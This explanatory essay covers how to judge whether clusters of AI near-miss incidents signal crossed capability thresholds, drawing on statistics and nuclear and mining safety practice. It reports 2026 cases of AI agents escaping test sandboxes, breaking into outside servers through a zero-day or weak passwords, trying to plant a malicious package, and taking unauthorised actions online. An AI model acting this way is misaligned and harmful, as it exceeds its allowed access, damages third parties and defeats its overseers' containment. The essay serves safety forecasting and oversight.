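# Clusters of near-miss incidents as leading indicators of AI capability thresholds

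## What near misses and capability thresholds are

Between July and October 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents, meaning AI models that take actions with tools over many steps, had acted on outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI was the first, announcing on July 21 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and on July 30 published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported three break-ins. A week later, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Meta had made a similar disclosure. On October 9, Anthropic described more cases, which were milder, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal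 use* (2026).

A forecaster, someone who puts probabilities on future events, has to consider two explanations for a jump in reports. These models may have crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of ability above which a model can do a dangerous kind of task reliably enough to matter, or the number of reports may have risen without any change in the models. Safety engineers have faced a similar problem for decades. As Tamuz (2004) explains in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, aviation and nuclear power have few accidents to learn from, so people in those industries also study near misses, and then have to work out which ones were meaningful.

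### Incidents, near misses and precursors

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused little or none. For example, a driver fails to see a stop sign behind an overgrown hedge and pulls out, and a cyclist swerves onto the pavement, unhurt. *Incident* is a broader term that covers both harm and near misses, so this event would still be an incident if the cyclist had broken a leg. Likewise, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that some include only actual harm, which would exclude the cyclist's near miss.

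A *precursor* is an event that contains some of the steps of a possible accident, so that fewer further failures would complete it. The near miss with the cyclist is one. So is the driver who sails past the hidden sign at three in the morning with nobody about. No one swerves and no one reports it, yet the accident needed only a cyclist. An agent that finds a forgotten route out of its test environment, and does nothing with it, is in the same position. (Tamuz uses "precursor" a little differently, for the contributing condition. At the junction that would be the hedge.)

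*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for an incident. At the junction it is the number of cars that pass, and for agents in testing it is the number of test runs, where each run is one attempt by a model at one task. The *incident rate* is incidents divided by exposure. Say the junction normally has one near miss a month, from 30,000 cars, and then has five in a single week. That looks like a *cluster*, which is more incidents of one type in a short period than expected at the usual rate. If 7,000 cars passed that week, the rate has risen about twentyfold and someone should check the hedge. If a motorway closure diverted traffic and 150,000 cars passed, five near misses is the number to expect at the old rate.

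The numerator of that fraction depends on how incidents are counted. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and counted three incidents, but those incidents involved six runs, because four separate runs attacked the same organisation. The rate is one in about 47,000 runs if we count incidents, or one in about 23,500 if we count the runs involved. Both figures are correct. Whether a repeated failure is one incident or many is one of the questions that Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved, so a forecaster comparing two companies should check that both count the same way.

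A *leading indicator* is a measurement that changes before the thing people want to predict. The near-miss rate at the junction is one if it climbs before the first serious crash. An AI agent that breaks into a server could already do it, so the incident comes after that model gained the ability. But the incident might still come before a formal test shows the ability, before other developers' models gain it, or before the first serious harm.

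### Three meanings of "capability threshold"

Some AI companies' published safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two such levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack and carry it out against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. A company chooses such a level with its own response in mind. At Critical, OpenAI requires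 safeguards while the model is still in development, whether or not it plans a release.

Engineers also use "threshold" to mean a level on a test, such as the score at which a model solves most of a set of hacking tasks. Most of the policies rely on test results to decide whether a model has crossed a written threshold, but no fixed rule links a particular score to that threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra had a perfect score on one public benchmark, but OpenAI still brought in experts to test it against a hardened browser and operating system before rating it Critical.

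A capability threshold can also mean the point at which a behaviour starts to turn up in use. This is the loosest of the meanings, because what turns up depends not only on the model's ability but also on whether it tends to try such things, what safeguards stand in the way, and how many chances it gets. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, but the task in those experiments had no other solution. More runs also make a behaviour more likely to appear, even when the model is the same. If a behaviour occurs once in 50,000 runs on average, a developer that makes 1,000 runs has about a 2% chance of seeing it, while one that makes 500,000 should expect about ten cases.

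In the summer of 2026, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, quoted several specialists who thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Tyler Johnson, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the policy supported this. But he acknowledged that the models might not qualify, because the policy asks for zero-days "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this case were of the most severe kind. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at High. On September 1 it declared a model Critical for the first time, but that model, Astra, had taken no part in the break-in.

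A forecaster who predicted in July that OpenAI would soon declare some model Critical would have been right, but wrong to expect it to be one of the models in the incident. The correct prediction deserves only modest credit, because the Critical rating came from tests that OpenAI would presumably have run on Astra before release anyway.

An incident bears most directly on the last meaning, the appearance of a behaviour in use, because it proves that the behaviour can occur under those conditions. It also sets a minimum for the tested level of ability, since the model did this at least once, but it does not show how reliably the model could do it again. How high that minimum is depends on what the agent had to overcome. OpenAI's models exploited a zero-day to get out of their environment. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that someone had left open, then broke into outside systems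 with what Anthropic called basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. These two break-ins support very different estimates of skill. Linking an incident to the written policy level requires such an estimate and an argument about the policy's wording. The tested level is therefore the useful target for forecasting, because it is a fact about the model that an incident can give evidence of and that somebody can later check.

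### The case for the inference

Leading developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other. Experts who spoke to Axios for *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) expected models that anyone can download, especially Chinese ones, to be able to repeat the feat in a matter of months. If developers do move this close together, then when a threshold is crossed, agents at several companies should start getting past security barriers that used to stop them at around the same time. A bug in one company's software would produce a burst of incidents only at that company. The spread of the 2026 disclosures across developers is therefore some evidence of a threshold, provided that the companies' incidents are separate.

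Real use also puts models into situations that tests leave out. A test writer has to think of a situation before testing it, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployment produces failures nobody anticipated. Executives at AI companies similarly told Mills that models often get past guardrails with techniques no human had thought of. One of Anthropic's agents, trying to plant a malicious package on a public software registry, looked for a free email provider so that it could open a registry account. That agent was being tested, as were most of the agents in the first disclosures. The episode was informative because the test had unintentionally extended into the real world, where the agent faced obstacles that no examiner had built.

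In one respect, incidents are better evidence of capability than test scores. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it. To address the second possibility, seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include commitments to elicit a model's full capabilities. A successful attack on a well-defended system shows that the model has the ability, though it can overstate how often the model would succeed.

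Finally, near misses are more frequent than disasters, so they arrive sooner. Suppose that one agent escape in a hundred did serious harm, each with the same independent chance. There would then be about a three-in-four chance that none of the first thirty escapes did serious harm, so there would probably be many warnings before the first disaster. Aviation had this kind of warning about the Boeing 757. Analysts at the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports, mostly from pilots, noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the wake of 757s even when following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, the finding did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, which acted only after several accidents. The AI industry is less able to catch such a pattern because it has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

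Treating a cluster of near misses as a sign that a model has crossed a capability threshold assumes that models below the threshold would rarely have produced the same incidents. If weaker models would have done the same things given the same opportunities, the cluster is weak evidence of greater ability, however alarming each incident is.

### Four rival explanations

More *exposure*, meaning more test runs, may explain the number of incidents. Developers make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small rate of misbehaviour can add up to tens of thousands of episodes, as Mills reported in September.

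A *common cause* is one fault that produces several incidents, so those incidents do not count as independent evidence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the same configuration mistake at Irregular, a testing contractor, led to Meta's case and Anthropic's first three.

More *searching and disclosure* raises the detection rate, which is the share of incidents that people notice and make public. For example, Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's announcement and found incidents dating back to April.

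*Chance* is always a candidate, since rare and unconnected events bunch together now and then with no cause behind the bunching.

These can all be true at the same time as a real gain in ability. The open connection at Irregular gave the agents an opportunity, but a model that couldn't find its way through an unfamiliar network would have been unable to use it. Earlier models may have had the same opportunity and failed to use it. A list of incidents can't show whether they did, because it leaves out runs in which nothing happened. Records of those runs would help, as would an experiment that gives an older model and a newer one the same open connection.

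## How a cluster of incidents should change an estimate

### The reporting equation

The number of reports to expect in any period is a product of three quantities:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × detection rate

Suppose a developer's agent misbehaves in one test run out of 20,000, and staff notice and publish 40% of the cases. If the developer makes 100,000 runs in a quarter, there are five incidents and two reports. In the next quarter the developer makes 300,000 runs, and a better monitoring tool raises that share to 80%. Now there are fifteen incidents and twelve reports. Reports have increased sixfold, but the agent is no more likely to misbehave in any given run.

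The number of reports is the product of the incident rate, exposure and the detection rate. A sixfold rise in the incident rate, with the other two unchanged, would also have given twelve reports, and no statistical method can separate the three from the count alone. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public databases of AI incidents, where exposure and the detection rate are usually both unknown.

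Both the number of runs and the detection rate were changing in 2026. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a single benchmark of 40 challenges and has since added more benchmarks, which means more runs. The detection rate changed more abruptly. For these incidents it was zero until July 23, when Anthropic went looking. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the break-in.

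The July search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts (the written records of test runs) for METR to review, Anthropic (2026) found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In October, it lowered its threshold for publication and released milder cases as part of an effort to publish standalone reports more often. A count that combines these cases with the earlier ones therefore partly reflects a change in publishing policy.

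Exposure should be measured by the number of opportunities for an incident. Anthropic's first review found a rate of one incident in 47,000 runs, counting only runs in which the model could have reached the internet. Dividing the four known incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives a rate of one in 120 million. But those transcripts include many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, and most of them probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. A developer that publishes only its total number of runs could therefore make its agents look thousands of times safer than they are.

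### Clusters that arise by chance

Reports arrive unevenly even when all three terms stay constant. If incidents happen independently and are equally likely at any moment, the number in a given period follows the *Poisson distribution*. When the average is m, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With an average of one incident a month, a month has no incidents 36.8% of the time, one incident 36.8% of the time, two 18.4% and three 6.1%. That leaves 1.9% for four or more.

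If a forecaster picks next March in advance and it turns out to have four incidents, that is a surprise. But most people notice an unusual month only after it happens, and it could be any month. The chance that all twelve months of a year stay below four is 0.981¹², or 79%, so there is a 21% chance that at least one reaches four. If the forecaster follows ten independent types of incident, such as sandbox escapes, leaked passwords and deleted files, and each averages one a month, the chance that at least one type reaches four incidents in some month of the year is about 90%.

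Counting by calendar month also misses some bursts. Four incidents between January 20 and February 10 may leave both months looking ordinary. Statisticians therefore slide a window of fixed length along the whole record. The largest count in any position of the window is called the *scan statistic*. A sliding window has more chances to include a burst, so large counts are less surprising. With one incident a month on average, the chance that some month-long window in a year contains four or more is about 43%, about twice the figure for calendar months.

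That 43% comes from an approximation that Understanding Uncertainty's *When is a 'cluster' a real cluster?* explains using cyclist deaths in London. Six cyclists died within two weeks in November 2013, when the average was about 0.6 deaths a fortnight. The probability of six or more deaths in one particular fortnight is about 1 in 35,000. The probability of this happening in at least one of the 208 separate fortnights in eight years is 0.6%, which rises to 2.4% if the fortnight can start at any time. Allowing for all these possible fortnights makes such a cluster over 800 times more likely, but still fairly surprising.

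Other clusters can be explained entirely by chance. Three passenger planes crashed within eight days in July 2014. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, in Significance's *Another tragic cluster but how surprised should we be* (2014), put the chance of this at about 1 in 1,000 for a particular eight-day window, given 91 crashes over the previous ten years. But the chance of it happening in some eight-day window during ten years was 59%, and three was the most likely number of crashes for the worst eight days of the decade. StatsChat's *Air flight crash risk* (2014) reached the same answer with a simulation that scattered 91 crashes at random over 3,650 days and found the worst stretch, repeated 10,000 times.

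Simulation also works for more complicated searches. A health agency looking for outbreaks may try windows of many lengths in many regions, which can add up to hundreds of thousands of windows. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) describes how the agency finds the most extreme window in the real data, then simulates many data sets with nothing unusual in them and runs the same search on each. If 30% of the simulated sets contain a window equally extreme, the real cluster is unremarkable. The simulation must copy everything the searcher did. If someone tried windows of one week, two weeks and a month before settling on two weeks, the simulation must include all three lengths.

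These examples mostly assume a known average, and nobody has a good one for AI incidents. One way around this is to take the total as given and look only at how the incidents are spread over time. *Recursive computation for evaluating the exact p-values* (2015) recounts how three New York hospitals recorded 62 miscarriages with a particular chromosome abnormality over 24 months. Fourteen of them fell within two consecutive months, where an even spread would put about five. If the 62 cases had fallen at random, some two-month stretch would have had 14 or more only 3.8% of the time. An AI forecaster could run the same test on a year of disclosures, though the result would show only whether the disclosures were bunched.

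*Changepoint tests* look for a lasting shift instead of a burst. They try different ways of splitting the record into stretches with different averages and keep the one that fits best. More splits always fit better, since enough of them could give every month its own average, so the test adds a penalty for each split and accepts it only if the improvement in fit is larger than the penalty. Abraham and colleagues applied this method to reports about self-driving cars and deepfakes. The results depend heavily on the size of the penalty, because the test reports noise as changepoints if the penalty is too low and misses real shifts if it is too high.

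A lasting shift is much easier to distinguish from chance than a single bad month is. Four incidents in a month are about 13 times as probable if the monthly average is four than if it is one, and three such months in a row are about 2,000 times as probable. Chance is then a very unlikely explanation, but a lasting rise in the number of test runs would produce the same record.

### Bayes' rule

To get from a cluster to a probability that models have crossed a threshold, a forecaster needs *Bayes' rule*. It is simplest with odds:

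odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Say a forecaster starts with a 10% probability (the *prior*) that models have crossed a threshold, which is odds of 1 to 9. A cluster then appears that had a probability of 0.6 if models had crossed the threshold and 0.2 if they had not. The likelihood ratio is 3, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 9, or 25%. If the cluster had a probability of only 0.02 without a crossing, the ratio would be 30 and the odds would become 30 to 9, or 77%.

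The whole difference comes from how often such clusters appear when the models haven't changed in any important way. Estimating that rate deserves at least as much work as estimating the 0.6, which people tend to focus on by arguing about whether a more capable model would do this sort of thing.

The figure of 0.02 is right if chance is the only rival explanation, because that is roughly the probability of four or more incidents in a month when the average is one. A figure near 0.2 can come from allowing for changes in exposure and detection. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that exposure has tripled and detection has doubled, as at the developer above. Reports would then average six a month, and the probability of four or more would be 85%. Weighting the two cases gives 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.85, or about 0.19, which lowers the forecaster's answer from 77% to about 26%.

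The estimate also depends on exactly what the forecaster learned. "Four or more" includes months with seven or eight incidents, which would be much stronger evidence than four. If the count was exactly four, and a crossing would have raised the average to four, the likelihood ratio is 13 instead of 30, and the probability of a crossing is 59% instead of 77%, even if chance is the only other explanation.

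Looking for clusters in many places also affects which prior to use. If the 10% was the probability that models would cross the threshold at some point during the year, spread evenly over twelve months, the prior for the month with the cluster is about 0.8%. Multiplying those odds by 30 gives a probability of about 20% that models crossed the threshold in that month. A forecaster can assign the full 10% to that month only if there is a reason that does not depend on the cluster, such as a major model release at the start of the month.

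The prior can be checked against how often reported clusters have turned out to be real. No such record exists for AI incidents, but public health has one. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 government investigations of 567 suspected excesses of cancer in neighbourhoods. Investigators confirmed 72 of the excesses (13%) as real increases. They linked three to a suspected environmental cause, with varying certainty, and only one investigation found a clear cause.

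Cancer clusters may be too pessimistic a comparison. Goodman and colleagues note that investigations of infectious disease clusters have been far more successful, and that occupational cancer clusters, such as mesothelioma among asbestos workers, have been more informative than neighbourhood ones. Mesothelioma is a specific and rare disease with an obvious exposure to check, unlike "all cancers on our street". By this reasoning, a cluster of incidents in which agents exploit unknown flaws to leave a sandbox is more informative than a cluster of "AI agents behaving badly", a category so broad that some incident will fit it every month.

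By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should also lower the estimate when no cluster appears. Suppose the probability of a cluster is 0.6 after a crossing and 0.2 otherwise. The probability of no cluster is then 0.4 after a crossing and 0.8 otherwise, a likelihood ratio of one half, so an estimate of 10% falls to about 5%. A forecaster who raises the estimate after each cluster but never lowers it during quiet periods will drift towards certainty that a threshold has been crossed, whatever the models can do.

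### Reports that share a cause

Suppose five reports arrive, each twice as probable if models have crossed the threshold. If the reports are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and the forecaster's estimate rises from 10% to 78%. But if all five share one cause, so that after the first report the other four were certain to follow whether or not models have crossed the threshold, the other four add no evidence. The ratio stays at 2, and the estimate rises to 18%.

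Most real cases lie in between. The general method is to take the reports in order and estimate how much more probable each one is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, *given the reports already in*. If the first has a ratio of 2 and each of the next four has a ratio of 1.2, the combined ratio is about 4.1 and the probability is 32%. A forecaster who doesn't know how the reports are connected can only place the probability between 18% and 78%, and would learn more from an hour spent tracing the connections than from a sixth report.

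Anthropic's fourth break-in, like the first three, traces back to the misconfiguration at Irregular, so the four are far from independent evidence about models in general. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a more independent case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the Irregular misconfiguration cannot explain this case.

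It isn't fully independent, though, because Mythos 5 was also the model in one of the four break-ins. When Anthropic later tested several models for recklessness and for reasoning biased towards carrying on with the task, Mythos 5 did unusually badly. That trait may have contributed to both incidents. A forecaster interested in what the industry's models can do should give two reports less weight if they involve the same model, even if their technical causes are separate.

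Incidents that share a cause are weaker evidence about ability, but the shared cause can be a reason to expect more incidents soon. The forum post *Plane crashes* describes a passenger the day after Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished, about to board a similar plane with the same airline on the same route. According to the post, the passenger is not wrong to worry more than usual that day, even though flying is safer in the long run than driving to the airport. Nobody knows what happened to the first plane, and whatever brought it down could still be present in the second.

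I think the same reasoning applies to test environments. Until someone finds the open connection, every run gives an agent another chance to use it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, which was sensible whether or not its models had crossed any threshold.

### Reports that set off other reports

A series of events is *self-exciting* if each event raises the chance of another soon afterwards, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The standard model is the *Hawkes process*, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes it as a mixture of background events, which occur by themselves, and offspring, which earlier events trigger. The rate of events at time t is

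λ(t) = μ + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over all earlier events at times tᵢ, and the function h describes how an event's influence fades with time. The *branching ratio* n is the average number of further events that each event triggers directly. If n is below 1, each burst eventually dies out, and the long-run average rate is μ / (1 − n).

Suppose one report a month appears spontaneously, and companies then start checking their own records whenever a competitor discloses an incident. If each report leads to 0.75 more on average, the spontaneous one leads to 0.75, those lead to another 0.56, and so on, for a total of four. Reports have quadrupled even though the incident rate hasn't changed.

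Self-excitation also makes bursts more common at the same average rate. A background rate of one report every two months and a branching ratio of 0.5 again average one report a month. If follow-up reports appear within the same month, the chance that a month has four or more reports is about 8%, compared with 1.9% for independent reports. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 64%, compared with 21%. A forecaster who uses the Poisson figures for a self-exciting series will give its clusters too much weight.

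In 2026, for example, each disclosure helped to produce the next. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, had found three incidents by the next day, and encouraged other labs to do the same when it published them. Preparing the transcripts of those incidents for METR then led to the discovery of a fourth.

The reports were self-exciting, meaning that one report made others more likely, but OpenAI's announcement did not cause Anthropic's break-ins, since the earliest were in January and April. Sorting incidents by when they happened instead of when they were reported can therefore often expose this effect. In a Poisson process, the variance of the monthly counts equals their mean, so a ratio well above 1 is a sign of clustering. Abraham and colleagues studied 75 incidents with self-driving cars and found a ratio of 1.2 by incident date, close to what independent events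 would give. For media reports the ratio was above 12, which is unsurprising, since 565 reports covered those 75 incidents and a dramatic crash gets many articles.

Self-excitation and a change in the underlying rate are very hard to tell apart from a list of dates alone, because both produce quiet stretches and busy ones. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, generated artificial series of independent events whose rate shifted from time to time, so the true branching ratio was 0. When they fitted a Hawkes model, the estimate was close to 1, which would mean that nearly every event had been triggered by an earlier one. *An estimation procedure for the Hawkes process* (2015) also warns that any outside fluctuation that affects the events will show up as self-excitation.

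A real jump in AI capability could therefore look like companies copying each other's disclosures, and vice versa. One remedy is to let the background rate of incidents vary and to estimate it together with the copying effect. *The statistical physics of discovering exogenous and endogenous factors* (2020) does this, but its estimate of the outside influence depends heavily on a setting that controls how quickly the background rate may change. If the rate can change fast enough, any burst will be counted as a change in the background.

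In *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, Sornette (2026) offers a partial way to distinguish self-exciting surges from those with an outside cause. He looks for temporary episodes in which the branching ratio rises above 1, meaning that each event triggers more than one other on average and activity grows exponentially. His method fits two models to the record, one with such an episode and one with an outside surge, and keeps whichever fits better. On simulated outside surges, it wrongly reported a self-exciting episode less than 1% of the time. But it can still mistake an outside surge for self-excitation if the analyst is wrong about how long an event keeps triggering others.

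Sornette tested the method on the 2015 outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in South Korea. It showed that patients infected from May 28 onwards were each passing the disease to fewer than one other person on average, although the number of new cases had not yet peaked. The later cases resulted from an earlier burst of infections in hospitals, where each patient had infected about four others. The results agreed with contact tracing, in which health workers had established who infected whom.

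AI incidents provide far less data. By a rough calculation, an analyst would need about thirty reports for an even chance of telling a branching ratio of 1.35 from a ratio of 1, even if they knew which report had triggered which. In the summer of 2026 there were only a handful of disclosures. Abraham and colleagues considered fitting Hawkes models to their own data, which covered more than ten years, but decided that there were too few incidents for a reliable fit. But AI companies often state why they started looking, which is equivalent to contact tracing and, with so few reports, more useful than any fitted model.

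### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation for a burst of reports would leave different traces in the records that developers keep.

| Explanation | What the records should show | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models crossed a threshold | More incidents per opportunity, beginning with particular models, at developers with unrelated test set-ups | Runs and incidents for each model on the same tasks |
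| More exposure | Incidents rising in step with runs | Weekly number of runs in which an incident was possible |
| More searching and disclosure | Reports bunched in time while the incidents themselves are spread out; more old and mild cases | Dates of occurrence, discovery and publication; what people searched, and how |
| Common cause | The same contractor, tool or setting in each case, and no more cases after a fix | Technical cause of each incident |
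| Reports setting off reports | Discoveries soon after another company's disclosure | Reason for each search, including searches that found nothing |
| Chance | Unrelated causes, and a return to the usual rate | Several years of comparable records |

Searches that find nothing are probably the most neglected evidence. If ten companies search after a disclosure and only the two that find something publish, outsiders see two more incidents and don't learn about the eight searches that found nothing. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts is useful partly because the company reported that it found nothing more of similar severity.

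Incident dates are the easiest information to provide. In Abraham and colleagues' self-driving data, incidents were reported an average of 170 days after they happened, so report dates alone could not show whether a burst of incidents lasted two weeks or half a year. They recommend legal deadlines for reporting, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest, and reports that include details about the system involved.

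A developer could also hold two terms of the reporting equation constant by drawing a random sample of the same number of runs from the same set of tasks each month and searching them all in the same way. Any lasting change in the count would then reflect the incident rate. The sample would have to be large. At one incident in 47,000 runs, a monthly sample of 141,000 runs would contain three incidents on average, and chance alone would produce six or more in about one month out of twelve. An audit of this size would detect a fourfold rise almost immediately but could take many months to confirm a doubling.

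Even a confirmed rise in the incident rate doesn't show whether the model has become more capable or only more likely to try. Because a long attack succeeds only if every step does, steady improvement at each step can also produce a sudden rise in successful attacks.

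## Precursor analysis in nuclear power and workplace safety

### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that workplace accidents follow a fixed ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries to one major injury. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio held everywhere, a factory could predict its number of major injuries by counting near misses, and preventing near misses would prevent major injuries in the same proportion.

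Heinrich based the ratio on about 50,000 incidents, but nobody can check it because the original data are unavailable. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) points out that it isn't even clear whether the data came from one workplace or a whole industry.

A more serious objection is that minor and fatal accidents often have different causes. Thick gloves, for example, reduce cut fingers in a factory but don't prevent boiler explosions. The safety specialist Fred Manuele argued that deaths often happen without any smaller accidents beforehand. Research on whether the causes differ is divided. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) cites one study that found different causes for minor and severe accidents and another that found the same ones.

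Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines, using records from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Mines must report injuries that need more than first aid, and also certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burn for over 30 minutes. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. The odds ratios below show how much each extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

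| Type of incident | Number | Odds ratio on its own | Odds ratio after adjusting for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Dangerous event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

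Larger mines have higher raw counts and more deaths. A mine with ten times the working hours had about six times the odds of a death, so mine size explained much of the raw counts' apparent ability to predict deaths. Hours worked measure exposure in mines, as test runs do for AI agents.

Near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment. Ten more near misses were associated with about 22% higher odds of a death, while lost-day injuries, which were over four times as common, did not clearly improve the prediction. Per hour worked, mines that went on to have a death had reported nearly seven times as many near misses as other mines, but only about twice as many lost-day injuries. One likely reason is that the law makes mines report only the near misses that could easily have killed someone. Another is the type of mine. Roof falls happen underground, nearly half of the mines were sand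 and gravel operations, and the analysis did not adjust for mine type, so some of the effect may just reflect the greater danger of underground mining.

The severity of the injuries mattered too. After adjusting for hours, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer were no different from mines that lost none.

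The counts in the table don't form a triangle. There are far more lost-day injuries than near misses because the reporting rules cover every lost-day injury but only a few kinds of near miss. Applying Heinrich's ratio to these near misses would give a meaningless number of expected deaths.

### How the nuclear regulator rates a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs an Accident Sequence Precursor programme that calculates how close each event brought the plant to *core damage* (overheating severe enough to damage the nuclear fuel), rather than using a fixed ratio. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure.

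The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s precursor program begins with the reports that plants must file about certain failures and shutdowns. There were 165 in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screeners compared each report with a list of criteria, such as a loss of power from the grid or the failure of an emergency cooling system, and discarded 141.

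For the remaining 24, analysts used models of the individual plants. These models contain *event trees*, diagrams that start with something going wrong and branch at each barrier, depending on whether it works. Every branch has a probability. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's first study derived these probabilities from operating records for 1969 to 1979 by comparing the number of failures with the estimated number of times the equipment had to work. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed and gives the other barriers their usual chance of failing.

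Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. Two diesel generators should start, and each fails one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power some other way, and fails one time in ten. The *conditional core damage probability*, meaning the probability of core damage given that the storm has cut the power, is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00004

or 1 in 25,000. Now suppose one generator was in pieces for maintenance when the storm arrived. Its probability of failing is 1, so the result is 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. If the other generator starts, both storms end in the same way, with the power on and nobody hurt, but the second brought the plant 50 times closer to an accident. NRC analysts rated a real event of this kind, at the Catawba plant in 1996, at 1 in 500 as well.

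The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as contaminated fuel, the answer for the first storm is about six times higher. A realistic model therefore has to include common causes.

Sometimes a barrier is broken but nothing happens to test it. A routine check might reveal that one generator had been broken for three months. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over that period. If the plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, the probability of losing it in those three months is 0.0125, and the probability of core damage is 0.0125 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 40,000. With both generators working, it would have been 1 in 2 million, so nearly all of the risk came from the fault.

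The NRC then compares the result with a cut-off. An event at or above 1 in a million is usually a precursor, and one at or above 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor. The cut-off is higher for some shutdowns, because the NRC works out how dangerous it would be for that plant to lose its normal cooling and excludes anything less dangerous. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor and cut grid power to half of its safety equipment. NRC analysts calculated a probability of 6 in a million, below the plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so the fire does not count as a precursor.

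Finally, the NRC looks for trends. It found ten precursors in 2024 and 74 over the ten years to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. It tested nine groups of precursors and found one trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors, which just reached the usual standard of statistical significance. Nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one such result by luck.

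The NRC also noticed a possible cluster of sixteen precursors in three years that involved failed diesel generators. This matched the highest count for any three years on record, although the ten-year trend test found no trend. The NRC took the lack of rising trends as a sign that its oversight was working. But with only about seven precursors a year, the test would have had only about an even chance of detecting a steady doubling of the rate over the decade.

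Counting precursors also ignores how much they differ in risk. Two of the 74, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors could fall by half while the total risk rose.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut the flow of water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve opened and closed repeatedly to let off pressure, then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. As the pressure fell, the water level rose in the pressuriser, the tank that the operators used to judge how full the system was. They thought there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply, although the reactor was losing water. The fuel was undamaged because they found the open valve in time and the reactor was running at only 9% of full power.

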